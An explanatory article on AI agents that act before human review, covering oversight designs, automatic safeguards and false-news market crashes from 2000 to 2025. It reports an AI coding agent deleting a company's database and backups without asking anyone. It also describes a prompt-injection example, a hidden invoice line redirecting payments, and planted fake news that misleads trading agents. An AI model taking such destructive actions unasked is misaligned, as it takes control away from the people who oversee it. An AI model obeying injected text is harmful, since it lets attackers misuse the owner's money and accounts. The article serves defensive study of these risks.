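# AI agents that act on information before a human has reviewed it: risks, safeguards and the evidence from automated trading

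## How automated systems come to act before anyone has checked

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that takes actions, such as placing orders, sending messages, running code or making payments, whereas an ordinary chatbot only produces text for a person to read. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, similarly defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Much of the material they work on comes from outside sources, such as news stories, e-mails, web pages, price feeds and software packages. An agent can read this material and act on it within seconds, often before anyone has checked whether it is true, safe or honest.

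The review gap is the time between an automated action and the first check by a human who could stop or undo it. Financial markets have had such a gap for decades, because trading programs react to prices and headlines faster than any person can read them. Language-model agents now create one in office work, programming and household investing. The American brokerage Robinhood opened its accounts to customers' own agents in May 2026. By the end of September, Robinhood (2026) counted more than 150,000 customers with such accounts and almost 30 million uses of its tools a day, or close to 200 per customer. Most of these are presumably price look-ups, but few customers can be reading them all.

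### One agent's cycle, and where a person can check it

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which an agent works. The agent's software keeps a text called the context, which holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent's tools have returned so far. The software sends the whole context to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a web search or a payment function. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the context and sends everything to the model again. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as complete.

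Suppose a customer has told a trading agent to sell her airline shares if serious bad news comes out. A search returns a headline saying that regulators have grounded the airline's fleet. The agent reads the headline, which means only that the text is added to the model's context. The model then makes a decision by outputting a request to sell 200 shares. The tools in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* include one that fetches current prices, one that simulates an order and returns warnings, and one that places the order, so the agent may read and decide a few more times before it places the order. The action takes effect when a buyer takes the shares. Robinhood also provides a tool for cancelling orders, but it works only on open orders, so it can't reverse the sale.

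The customer could check before the action, if the software waits for her to confirm the sale, and then there is no review gap. She could check afterwards, by reading the day's trades in the evening. A firm with many agents might have a supervisor look at a sample, say one action in fifty. If nobody checks, the first sign of trouble is the account balance. Engineers have names for most of these arrangements. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a study of the loops in which programmers run agents, describes a human as "in the loop" when a person approves every consequential action before it runs, "on the loop" when a person watches alerts and steps in on exceptions, and "out of the loop" when the agent acts alone. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a common hybrid, the escalation trigger: the agent runs freely until a risk signal, such as sensitive data or an irreversible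 operation, halts it and calls in a person.

Whether a person checks an action before it happens often depends only on a setting. The agents that Robinhood is building into its app require approval for each trade by default, but the customer can turn this requirement off at any time. A planned feature named Loops will run a strategy while the customer sleeps. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns that trading by outside agents that customers connect may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time.

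Anthropic examined nearly a million tool uses by agents running on its models and found that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* reports that 36% of programmers' lo designs include human approval, mostly for actions that are destructive, financial or visible to outsiders. These figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic used a model to classify single actions and counted any form of human involvement, while the paper counted designs and only approval. Neither figure establishes that the person looked carefully.

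Anthropic's data on its programming agent, Claude Code, also show that people change how they check its work as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving to monitoring, which seems right, though monitoring is demanding when half of all turns end within about 45 seconds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls it impossible to approve every action in a long chain, and recommends a mixture of approval points, monitoring and batch review that depends on how risky and reversible each action is. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes that while an action awaits approval, only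 the steps that depend on it be held back, so the rest of the job can continue.

### Instructions, evidence and data that harms by itself

Incoming content can cause a fast-acting agent to harm its owner in different ways. Choi and colleagues divide the context into instructions, which are meant to guide the model, and agent data, which the agent retrieves or generates as it works. Agent data is not supposed to control the agent, but the agent still bases decisions on it.

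In *prompt injection*, someone places text in content an agent reads, and the agent treats it as an instruction. Suppose a property manager's agent pays small repair invoices as they come in by e-mail. One invoice contains a line in white letters on a white background telling automated systems to send this and all later payments to a new bank account, and the agent complies. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to how language models work. A database can keep commands separate from stored data, but a language model receives one stretch of text and predicts the next piece of it, with nothing to mark one sentence as an order and another as material to work on. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever eliminate the problem entirely, and advises developers to use safeguards outside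 the model to limit what the system can do. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls such attacks "agent hijacking" when they lead to harmful actions, and its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces them to the same mixing of trusted instructions with outside data.

*Information injection* is false content that gives no instruction but changes what the agent believes, and so what it does. Suppose a coffee roaster's purchasing agent reads an invented report that frost has destroyed a third of Brazil's harvest, and buys six months' supply at a panic price. The agent did exactly what the roaster wanted it to do in a frost, but there was no frost. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) distinguishes this from prompt injection, which targets the model's instructions rather than the evidence the agent trusts. A perfect filter for hidden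 commands would pass the frost report, because it contains none. Requiring an independent source to confirm a claim before the agent acts on it might help. In Wang and Saxena's tests on trading agents, fabricated news changed what the agent did in 62% of trials, compared with 14% for planted instructions.

*Hazardous data* is content that does harm by being processed or stored. For example, a programming agent might install each new version of a software library as soon as it appears, including one with a script that copies every password on the machine during installation. The content does not have to persuade the model of anything, and it need not be malicious, since a faulty update from an honest supplier can also stop a thousand computers. The category also includes poisoned memory. Many agents save notes for later sessions, and a bad note keeps influencing the agent long after the page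 it came from has disappeared. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that false information in memory changed 82 of 1,064 answers to multiple-choice questions whose wording stayed the same. The effect ranged from none to about a third of answers, depending on the model and the subject. A poisoned note may contain a lie or a command, so this category overlaps with the other two, but it differs in that the harm persists in storage, where a reviewer who looks only at the latest action will not see it.

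An agent can also go wrong when its input is sound. In April 2026 the programming agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, relays the account of the founder, Jer Crane, that the agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and chose deletion as the fix without asking anyone. Farrant's report mentions no attacker and no false information. The error was in the agent's reasoning, so checking sources or screening content for hidden commands would not have prevented it. Requiring approval before deletion would have, and so would using an account without permission to delete. Much of the commentary on agents groups such errors with the other failures because in both cases the agent acts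 before anyone has reviewed the action.

### Undoing an action, and stopping the next one

Two days after the deletion, Crane confirmed that PocketOS had its data back. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets fairly strict conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever wants to restore it must already have the authority to do so without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An action that meets all three conditions is *reversible*. The PocketOS deletion does not meet them, because rental businesses spent more than 30 hours without their bookings. When exact restoration is impossible, compensation may still be possible, such as a refund or buying back the airline shares at their current price. An action is *irreversible* when nobody can restore the earlier state or make good the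 difference within limits the owner accepts. The standard example is a message that its recipient has read, because deleting it does not remove what the recipient learned.

Irreversible actions look rare or common depending on whether one counts tool uses or the tools themselves. Anthropic classed 0.8% of tool uses as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi rated the tools and put 115 of 536, about a fifth, in their most severe class, though these are draft ratings made with AI assistance. Agents evidently spend most of their time reading and editing, even though they have access to dangerous tools. For those tools, the timing of the human check is critical. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks only after it has acted.

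When nobody can check in time, automatic controls have to do some of the work. Trading has used versions of all the following.

- A *circuit breaker* is a rule that halts or slows activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. In American markets, according to the investor glossary entry *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, the thresholds for halting trading everywhere are falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500 share index within a day.
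- A *hard limit* is a cap on size, loss or rate that operates outside the model, so that the model's output cannot override it. Robinhood's agents can trade only with the money in a separate account, whatever they read or conclude.
- A *kill switch* lets a person or a monitoring system stop an automated system entirely. European trading rules require something narrower: ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's securities regulator, says that a firm must be able to pull any or all of its outstanding orders at once. Completed trades stand, and for the same reason *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) doubts that kill switches will be of much use against agents whose actions are irreversible.
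- A *latency rule* imposes a minimum delay between receiving information, or placing an order, and its taking effect. A ten-second hold on every order would be one. The delay helps only if a person or a program uses it to check something.

### What a delay costs

The cost of a review gap follows from simple multiplication:

loss before the stop = actions per minute × loss per harmful action × minutes until stopped

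Suppose an agent takes 10 harmful actions a minute and each loses $50. If its owner notices after 12 minutes and needs another 3 to shut it down, the loss is 10 × $50 × 15, or $7,500. If the owner notices after 1 minute and still needs 3 to shut it down, the loss falls to $2,000. Of that, $1,500 comes from the slow shutdown, which better monitoring would not reduce. A hard limit of $1,000 on losses would stop the agent after 20 actions, or two minutes, however long the owner is away.

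The same calculation gives the expected loss when a reviewer checks only a sample of actions. If the reviewer checks a random one in fifty, immediately and without mistakes, the first harmful action they catch will on average be the fiftieth, after 5 minutes. If stopping the agent then takes 3 minutes, the expected loss is $4,000.

The formula makes three assumptions that do not always hold. It assumes that the owner can see losses as they occur, but a purchase made on false news looks fine until the truth comes out, so a cap on losses may take effect too late where a cap on spending would have limited the damage. It also assumes that the harm comes from many small actions. At PocketOS a single command did all the damage, and noticing it sooner after it ran could at best have shortened the outage. Finally, it assumes that only one agent is acting. If a thousand agents with the same $1,000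 limit act on the same false headline, they can lose a million dollars together while each stays within its limit.

### Why the evidence begins with trading

Markets offer the best past evidence because automated trading has gone on for so long and is so well recorded. Losses are measured in money, prices are public to the second, and regulators investigate the worst days. The rules on *Resilience of Trading Systems*, which Britain kept from the EU, also require a firm to be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order it sends. Few companies could trace their AI agents' e-mails in such detail. Exchanges have introduced halts and delays on known dates, so economists can compare trading before and after. Cause and effect are also clear in some cases, as when a false tweet about explosions at the White House sent American shares down within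 minutes in April 2013.

Evidence on language-model agents is newer and more mixed. Experimenters plant false news or hidden instructions and count how often an agent's behaviour changes. This isolates the cause, but only under conditions the experimenters chose. Simulated markets can show what happens when many agents read the same headline, if the simulated traders behave enough like real ones. Reports of incidents in deployed systems describe real damage, often as told by the injured party, but rarely include how many similar agents ran without incident. Studies of human reviewers test whether a person who looks at a harmful action will recognise it, which all the calculations above assume.

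## False and outdated news that moved automated markets

False stories moved share prices within minutes long before language models had trading accounts. Four episodes, from 2000, 2008, 2013 and 2025, left records detailed enough to follow almost minute by minute. All four were information injection, because the stories contained no instructions for a program to follow. The records are much clearer about when prices moved than about who or what was trading, so the part machines played has to be inferred, mostly from timing.

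### A fake press release and an undated article

In August 2000 Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old college student in California, was losing money on a bet against Emulex, a maker of components for data storage networks. He had sold 3,000 shares short at about $80, which means he sold borrowed shares hoping to buy them back for less. A week later the price was over $113. According to a complaint by the American stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission or SEC (2000), Jakob then posed as a representative of Emulex and e-mailed a fake press release to Internet Wire, a distributor where he had recently worked. The release claimed that the SEC was investigating Emulex's accounts, that the chief executive had resigned and that the company would restate its profit as a loss.

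Internet Wire issued the release at 9:30 a.m. on 25 August. At 10:13 a news service ran a headline taken from it, and in the next 16 minutes the price fell by almost $61, more than half its value. Nasdaq, the exchange where Emulex traded, learned from the company that the release was false and halted trading at 10:29. The price rebounded when trading resumed and ended the day at $105.75. Jakob had meanwhile closed his bet and bought 3,500 more shares, for a total profit of over $241,000. Other investors lost millions of dollars, and those who had already sold did not benefit from the rebound.

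The fake Emulex release was out for 43 minutes before the headline, but the SEC dates the fall in the share price from the headline. The SEC's *Mark S. Jakob*, a later notice about the case, adds that several news organisations republished the release. They apparently did not check with Emulex first, which could have denied it at once. Nothing in the SEC's account suggests that trading programs read the release, and people could have done all the selling in 16 minutes.

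In the United Airlines case, the documented role of a program was finding the story. On 7 September 2008, a December 2002 article about the bankruptcy of United's parent company appeared among the most-viewed business stories on the website of the *Sun-Sentinel*, a Florida newspaper. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) uses press reports to reconstruct what followed. A Google News program found and indexed the page, which apparently carried no date tying it to 2002. The next morning, an employee of a financial information company found the article while searching the internet for recent bankruptcies and sent a summary to Bloomberg's service for finance professionals.

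| Time, 8 September 2008 | Event | United's share price |
|---|---|---|
| 10:53 | The summary goes to Bloomberg's service | $11.85 |
| 10:57 | A steep fall begins | |
| 11:00 | The price reaches its low | $3.00 |
| 11:03 | A headline citing the article appears on Bloomberg News terminals | |
| 11:07 | Nasdaq halts trading | about $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg carries United's denial | halted |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes | about $11.25 |
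| Close | | $10.92 |

At its lowest, the share price was 76% below the previous day's close. It reached that low three minutes before the headline appeared, so the sellers must have been acting on the summary, the article itself or the falling price. The price had recovered more than half of the fall when trading was halted, nine minutes before United denied the story, so some buyers presumably doubted it without waiting for the denial. Techdirt's *United Airlines Shares Plummet 75% On Misinformation* (2008) reported that 54 million shares had been traded by then.

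According to Schaper, reporting for the US broadcaster NPR, the research firm insisted that the article had carried the date 8 September 2008, while a Tribune company spokesman replied that its content clearly related to 2002. The share price in the article supported Tribune's account. It was given as 97 cents, but United's shares opened that day at around $12. A reader who compared the two prices would have known that something was wrong, and a program written to make the same comparison could have done so in a fraction of a second.

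Carvalho and colleagues cite another study, by Lei and Li, which found that investors traded far more often during the sharp moves, but not in larger amounts. They also used a type of order that takes whatever is on offer at several exchanges at once. This pattern shows haste, but both software and people using ordinary trading screens would easily produce it.

### How long the United price took to recover

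The denial was public more than an hour before trading resumed, so the price should have returned to where it would have been without the story. Carvalho and colleagues tested whether it did. They first estimated how United's shares normally moved with other prices:

United's return = constant + *a* × market return + *b* × airline industry return + *c* × oil price return + residual

All returns are measured in excess of a risk-free interest rate. The residual is the part of United's return that market, airline and oil prices do not explain. The researchers estimated *a*, *b* and *c* from 15-minute intervals between March and 5 September 2008, when the equation explained about 40% of the variation in United's return. They then used the actual values of the other three prices from 8 September onwards to calculate the path that United's shares would probably have followed if nobody had found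 the old article.

After three trading sessions the shares were still more than two standard deviations below the predicted path. They came within one standard deviation of it in the sixth session and matched it on the seventh day. Shares in American, Continental, Delta and US Airways followed the same pattern, but less severely, although the article had reported nothing new about those airlines. They fell 26% to 32% at worst, ended the day down 2.5% to 5.3%, and also recovered slowly. At the lowest prices, the five airlines together had lost about $3.5 billion in market value.

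Carvalho and colleagues considered three explanations for the delay: the shares had become harder to trade, investors had lost faith in information about United, and the false story had appeared just as banks were getting into trouble, a week before Lehman Brothers collapsed. None of these explained it. The finding comes from a single event in an unusually turbulent month, and the equation leaves 60% of the variation unexplained, so the recovery time can't be estimated very precisely. Still, the gap was well outside the normal range for several days after the correction was public, so measuring the damage only up to the correction would understate it.

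### The hacked Associated Press tweet

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, one of the world's largest news agencies, and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Stephen Gandel reported in Fortune that the tweet went out at 1:07:50 p.m. Wang, Kisling and Lam (2013) reported in *Fake Tweet Erasing $136 Billion Shows Markets Need Humans*, a Bloomberg story from the same day, that the S&P 500 fell from about 1,578 to 1,563 by 1:10. The drop was about 1%, which across the whole American market came to $136 billion. The index recovered within three minutes and closed slightly above its level before the tweet.

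No circuit breaker stopped the fall. For most individual shares, the rule required a move of 10% in five minutes, and large companies such as Apple and Exxon Mobil had lost about 1%. The first warnings came quickly by human standards. At 1:11 Dataminr, a firm that scans Twitter for investors, told its clients that someone had probably hacked the account, citing a tweet by a reporter in the White House basement. Prices were already recovering by then, according to a wire report in Carrier Management (2013), an insurance trade journal.

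People in the market disagreed immediately about who had sold. Rick Fier, who ran share trading at the brokerage Conifer Securities, told Bloomberg that no human had believed the story and only computers had reacted. Jonathan Corpina, a trader on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, thought that programs reading headlines might have started the selling and that other programs then joined in, but neither offered trading data.

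Eric Hunsader, head of the market research firm Nanex, did look at the data, and he concluded instead that people had sold first and programs had started selling once prices were falling. He told Fortune that high-frequency firms, which trade by computer in fractions of a second, did not react until 15 seconds after the tweet. A program that trades on headlines normally reacts within milliseconds. He also estimated that a fifth of the market's trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds.

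The fifteen-second lag is good evidence against a program that sold the instant it detected the word "explosion". It is weaker evidence that people sold first, because timing alone can't distinguish a person from a slower program. A person could read one sentence and press a button in fifteen seconds, but a program might also have waited until enough users had repeated the message, which was retweeted 4,000 times in under five minutes.

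Karppi and Crawford's *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* concludes that the speed of the event and the secrecy of the programs make it difficult to establish what caused what, and the evidence so far supports this. Karppi goes further in Gambini (2015), *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic*, saying that it is almost impossible to find out exactly what particular trading programs do because firms keep them secret. Gambini nevertheless writes that algorithms launched a "panicked trading spree", then acknowledges a few paragraphs later that nobody knows for sure. Many later accounts repeat the claim about algorithms without mentioning the uncertainty.

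The role of machines after the first sale is clearer, and some of the automated selling did not involve reading the news. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when a share drops to a set price. According to Carrier Management, these orders added to the selling. They reacted to the tweet only through its effect on prices, so a filter on false news could not have protected the investors who placed them.

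Other programs made the fall worse by withdrawing their offers. Traders called liquidity providers normally keep standing offers to buy and sell, and earn the small difference between the two prices. When news breaks, an offer made a second earlier may be at the wrong price, and whoever is slowest to cancel takes the loss. Baldauf and Mollner (2016), in *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck*, used the tweet to measure this on the Toronto Stock Exchange, where the data identify the brokerage behind each trade. They ranked the brokerages by speed, based on their behaviour earlier that morning, and compared how the faster and slower ones fared after the tweet.

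Immediately after the tweet, a faster brokerage's standing offers took part in 11.55 fewer lots of trading per second than a slower one's, after adjusting for how much each had traded before. A lot is usually 100 shares. Once such trades became profitable again, the faster brokerage took part in 46.29 more lots per second. Its net advantage was $0.79 per second, about as much as an average liquidity provider earns from this activity. Faster firms therefore avoided the bad trades and left them to slower ones. The figures are for brokerages, each of which may trade for many clients, so they cannot be traced to a single program. They also cover only who lost money from the fall in Canada, not who started it in New York.

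Several details should have made a careful reader suspicious. AP's normal style would have been "President Obama" or just "Obama", and the tweet capitalised "Explosions". No other news organisation was reporting an attack on one of the most closely watched buildings in the world. Corpina telephoned a client who worked two blocks from the White House, and the client said that he was looking at it and nothing was going on. This was an independent check, because the client's information did not come from AP. It also took little effort, but the whole fall lasted about two minutes, and many people would not have got through to anyone in that time.

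### When repetition looks like confirmation

On 7 April 2025 investors saw the same claim on one outlet after another, but hardly any of the reports were independent. American shares had been falling since President Trump announced broad tariffs on 2 April. At about 8:30 that Monday morning a Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, whether the administration would consider pausing the tariffs for 90 days. Hassett replied that the president would decide what the president would decide.

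*Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause* (Czopek, 2025), an investigation for the fact-checker PolitiFact, traced how others reported this answer. At 10:11 an X account called Hammer Capital, with nearly 700 followers, posted that according to Hassett, Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. Two minutes later "Walter Bloomberg", an anonymous account with 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News, posted the same words. At about 10:14 presenters on the business channel CNBC, trying to explain a sudden rally, read out the claim. One of them said they would try to find its source, but an on-screen caption repeated it. Reuters then published a story that credited CNBC.

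By this point an investor could find the claim on social media, on a leading business channel and from an international news agency. Nobody who passed it on had confirmed it with the White House. According to Jones (2025), in *How a false headline about a tariff 'pause'*, Walter Bloomberg, an account that had helped spread the claim, cited Reuters as a source for it in a later post.

Suppose an investor initially puts the odds of a tariff pause at 1 to 20, and a given outlet is five times as likely to report a pause when it is true as when it is false. One report raises the odds to 5 to 20, a probability of 20%. If three such outlets each check the claim independently and report it, the odds rise to 125 to 20 (5 × 5 × 5 to 20), a probability of about 86%. If the second and third outlets merely copied the first, the probability is still 20%. A corroboration rule that counts outlets would therefore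 accept the copied claim, while one that traces each report to its origin would hold it back.

Czopek found that prices began to climb at 10:09, two minutes before the earliest post that anyone has located. Hammer Capital later said that it had repeated a headline that trading desks were circulating from 10:09. The owner of the Walter Bloomberg account told the *Wall Street Journal* that the people running it had seen another account's post and judged it credible "given the market movement". The claim may have caused the rally that they took as confirmation.

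Nobody has identified the original headline, so it is impossible to tell whether the first buyers were reacting to it, to something else, or to each other. Prices began rising before the known posts on X, so those posts cannot have started the rise, though an earlier post that hasn't been found could have. The known posts probably did keep it going. These accounts don't show how much of the buying came from programs, but a program that buys when prices rise could have joined in without processing the headline.

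The White House press secretary told CNBC that the report of a tariff pause was "fake news", and the channel broadcast this at 10:33, 24 minutes after stocks began to climb. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* reported a swing of about 8% in roughly half an hour. Jones gives an estimate of $2.4 trillion for the market value gained and lost. The S&P 500 ended the day only 0.2% down, but anyone who had bought near the top faced a large loss by the time of the denial.

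ForexLive, a website that covers currency markets, handled the same headline better. At 10:14 it published an article warning that the headline's source was unclear, which took no longer than repeating the claim. The report of 7 April was false because Hassett had not said what it attributed to him. But two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries, excluding China, so an agent that had dismissed the whole idea of a pause as fiction would have been wrong.

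### Separating machine reading from the news

A false or misleading story can affect prices through people, programs or both, and none of the four cases separates the two effects. Von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2015), in *First to "Read" the News*, found a way to separate them for ordinary news. They studied RavenPack, a service that processes every article on the Dow Jones Newswire and sends its customers scores that their trading programs can use. The scores arrive about 300 milliseconds after the article. One measures sentiment, meaning whether the news is good or bad for a company. Another measures how relevant the article is to the company, from 0 to 100. An article about a takeover may be highly relevant to the buyer but hardly relevant to the bank advising it.

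Comparing share prices before and after an article would not isolate the effect of RavenPack's scores, because people also react to the article itself. An ideal experiment would withhold the scores for a random selection of articles. The researchers approximated this by using RavenPack's mistakes. The company had improved its software over time and had run each version on old articles going back to 2004, so the researchers could see how a later version scored an article that an earlier one had scored wrongly.

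1. The relevance score from the newest version, released in September 2012, serves as the best estimate of how much an article really mattered to the company.
2. The score from the older version in use at the time is what customers' programs actually received. RavenPack advised customers to ignore scores below 90, so the researchers treated 90 as the dividing line.
3. Among articles that the newest version rates as relevant, the researchers compare those that the older version also labelled relevant with those it missed. The articles are about equally important, but only the first group gave trading programs a signal.
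4. They repeat the comparison for the years before April 2009, when the service went live. Nobody could trade on the labels then, so any difference would have to come from the articles themselves.

The two versions sort articles into four groups, each with its own prediction.

| | Older version: relevant | Older version: not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Newest version: relevant** | Correct signal: prices should react fast and stay there | Missed: prices should react more slowly |
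| **Newest version: not relevant** | False alarm: prices should react fast, then reverse | Correctly ignored: little or no reaction |

While the service was live, the comparison in the third step covered 314,570 correctly labelled cases and 7,342 missed ones, each case being one article about one company. The researchers took the first five seconds after an article as the period in which only programs can react, and two minutes as enough for people to read it and trade. They measured speed as

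speed = size of price change in first 5 seconds ÷ (that change + size of change from second 6 to second 120)

If a share's price moves by 2 cents in the first five seconds and by another 8 cents over the rest of the two minutes, its speed is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. Speed averaged 13.2%, and it was 1.3 percentage points higher for correctly labelled articles than for missed ones, a difference of about a tenth of the average. Correctly labelled articles also had a higher proportion of the two minutes' trading volume in the first five seconds, by about half a percentage point against an average of 5.8%. Neither difference appeared in the years before the launch, which is strong evidence that the signal caused them.

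Prices adjusted faster, but liquidity, the ease with which investors can trade without moving the price, fell. The researchers measured it by the effective spread (how far trades take place from the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell) and by how much the price moves for each dollar traded. They report both on a scale where 0.5 means an article made no difference. A correct label raised each measure by 0.013 or 0.014, which from a starting point of 0.5 means that trading became roughly 5% or 6% more expensive in those seconds. This is probably because traders who expect someone faster to exploit their offers make worse ones or withdraw, as Baldauf and Mollner documented in Toronto.

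The false alarms are the closest match to a program acting on bad information. The researchers lacked a good comparison group for these articles, which were less important than those in the top row and more important than those correctly ignored. They instead compared false alarms after the launch with articles of the same kind before it. Within five seconds, the price moved 0.56 basis points (0.0056%) further in the direction of the sentiment score after the launch than before it, or about half a cent on a $100 share.

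Between second 6 and second 120, the price then moved back by an estimated 0.66 basis points, slightly more than the original distortion. This estimate is not statistically significant, but a graph of average prices supports it. The graph shows the reversal beginning after about 30 seconds, roughly when a quick human reader would have finished the article and placed a trade. The researchers conclude that people corrected the programs' mistake. That is reasonable, but they could see only prices and volumes, so slower programs might have corrected it instead.

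The 2015 version warned that such distortions might increase volatility and make markets less stable. The journal version, von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2020), describes them as small and quickly corrected, which fits the numbers better. It also reports that the service affected prices most when the article was a press release, which is what Jakob forged. An earlier draft, von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2018), attributes this to press releases being timelier and easier for software to interpret.

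In the 2015 paper, traders relied more on RavenPack's scores in industries where the scores had recently been accurate. Where past accuracy was one standard deviation higher, the sentiment score's effect on prices in the first five seconds was 57% to 100% larger. It is sensible to rely on a source in proportion to its record, but this also makes a hijacked AP account much more dangerous than a new account with no followers, because the hacker's false posts benefit from AP's record.

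### Fabricated articles and the cost of exposing them

RavenPack's errors concerned genuine news. The best material on deliberate fabrication on a larger scale than one hoax comes from an undercover SEC investigation into fraudulent articles promoting shares on financial websites. Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2023), in *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation*, found that the articles raised share prices and increased trading by retail investors (members of the public who trade on their own account). An earlier version of the study, *Fake News*, reported a temporary effect on the share prices of small companies and none on those of large ones.

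The difference by size makes sense, since more analysts and professional investors follow a large company and can recognise a baseless story about it. A single false article can do great damage to a company that few people follow. In 2018, a report falsely accused the property company Farmland Partners of fabricating earnings, and its shares fell by over 40% in a day (University of Colorado Boulder, 2025). But size does not protect a company when the story concerns the whole market and seems to come from AP or Reuters, and in 2013 and 2025 shares in some of the largest companies in the world moved together after such stories.

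Kogan and colleagues also found that after the SEC made the fraud public, retail investors traded less on all articles from the affected websites, including honest ones. For small companies, trading volume fell by 23.5%. Some of that caution was presumably justified, but it means that false news can harm people who never believed it, by making them less willing to act on true news. A safeguard that makes an agent distrust every source after one hoax would do similar harm.

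### Why the cases and the statistics give such different sizes

United's shares lost 76% in a few minutes, more than ten thousand times the move of about 0.005% after a typical false alarm at RavenPack. Both figures can be right because the four cases became famous for being extreme. Nobody has counted the false headlines that traders saw and ignored, so we can't use these cases to estimate the probability that the next one will move prices. They do show that large moves can happen, that most of the damage can come before any correction, and that a claim can spread widely when a few outlets repeat one another.

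The RavenPack study isolates the contribution of software, which no account of the AP tweet can do. This is possible only because RavenPack made thousands of small mistakes about unremarkable articles. We can learn little from averages over such mistakes about a rare message that sends many programs in the same direction at once. The study also covers only one service, at a time when programs reduced an article to a few scores and could not weigh a claim against its context, whereas a language model might.

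Exchanges and regulators could in principle supply some of the missing evidence by matching the first orders of 23 April 2013 to the firms that sent them, as was partly possible with the Toronto data, and asking those firms what triggered each order. The rest requires experiments, but planting false headlines in a live market would be fraud, so researchers have replayed hoaxes like these to language-model agents instead.

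## Trading software that outran its operators: 2010 and 2012

Automated trading can do great damage without any false news. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the brokerage Knight Capital lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Official investigators reconstructed both events in detail, but the cause is much clearer at Knight, where all the failures occurred inside one company.

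### A sell order with no price limit

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, published a joint report on the flash crash in September 2010. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of its summary. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price tracks the S&P 500. An investor who owns shares can quickly guard against a fall in the market by selling E-minis, because gains on the contracts offset losses on the shares.

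Investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. the value of standing offers to buy the E-mini had shrunk to $2.65 billion, from nearly $6 billion in the early morning. At 2:32 a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It left the work to a program that followed one rule:

contracts to sell = 9% × contracts that all traders exchanged over the previous minute

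The rule did not depend on price and set no minimum time for the sale, and the whole order took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale by the same company had combined manual trading with programs that accounted for price and time, and its first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

A rule based on volume treats heavy trading as a sign of plenty of willing buyers, but volume also rises when the same contracts keep changing hands. If the program sells 900 contracts to high-frequency firms, which then trade them among themselves five times, those trades add 4,500 contracts to the volume. The program then sells another 405, although no long-term investor has bought anything.

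On 6 May, high-frequency firms bought about 3,300 contracts more than they sold, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., while the price fell by 3%. As volume rose, the fund's program sold faster. In 15 seconds shortly after 2:45, the high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Offers to buy had shrunk to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7%.

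### Five seconds without trading

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. According to *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the exchange's computer stops trading when a chain of orders would push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points in either direction. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. An auction then sets a new starting price and normal trading resumes.

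If the five-second pause helped, it was probably by letting buy orders accumulate while nobody could sell, since few people can reconsider a decision that quickly. The price stabilised when trading resumed, and by 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the drop. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with bringing back buyers and sellers and with the eventual recovery, and the timing supports this. However, FIA, a futures industry association, reported that CFTC staff found the market had only partly recovered. The gap between the best offers to buy and sell soon returned to normal, but there were still far fewer offers than before.

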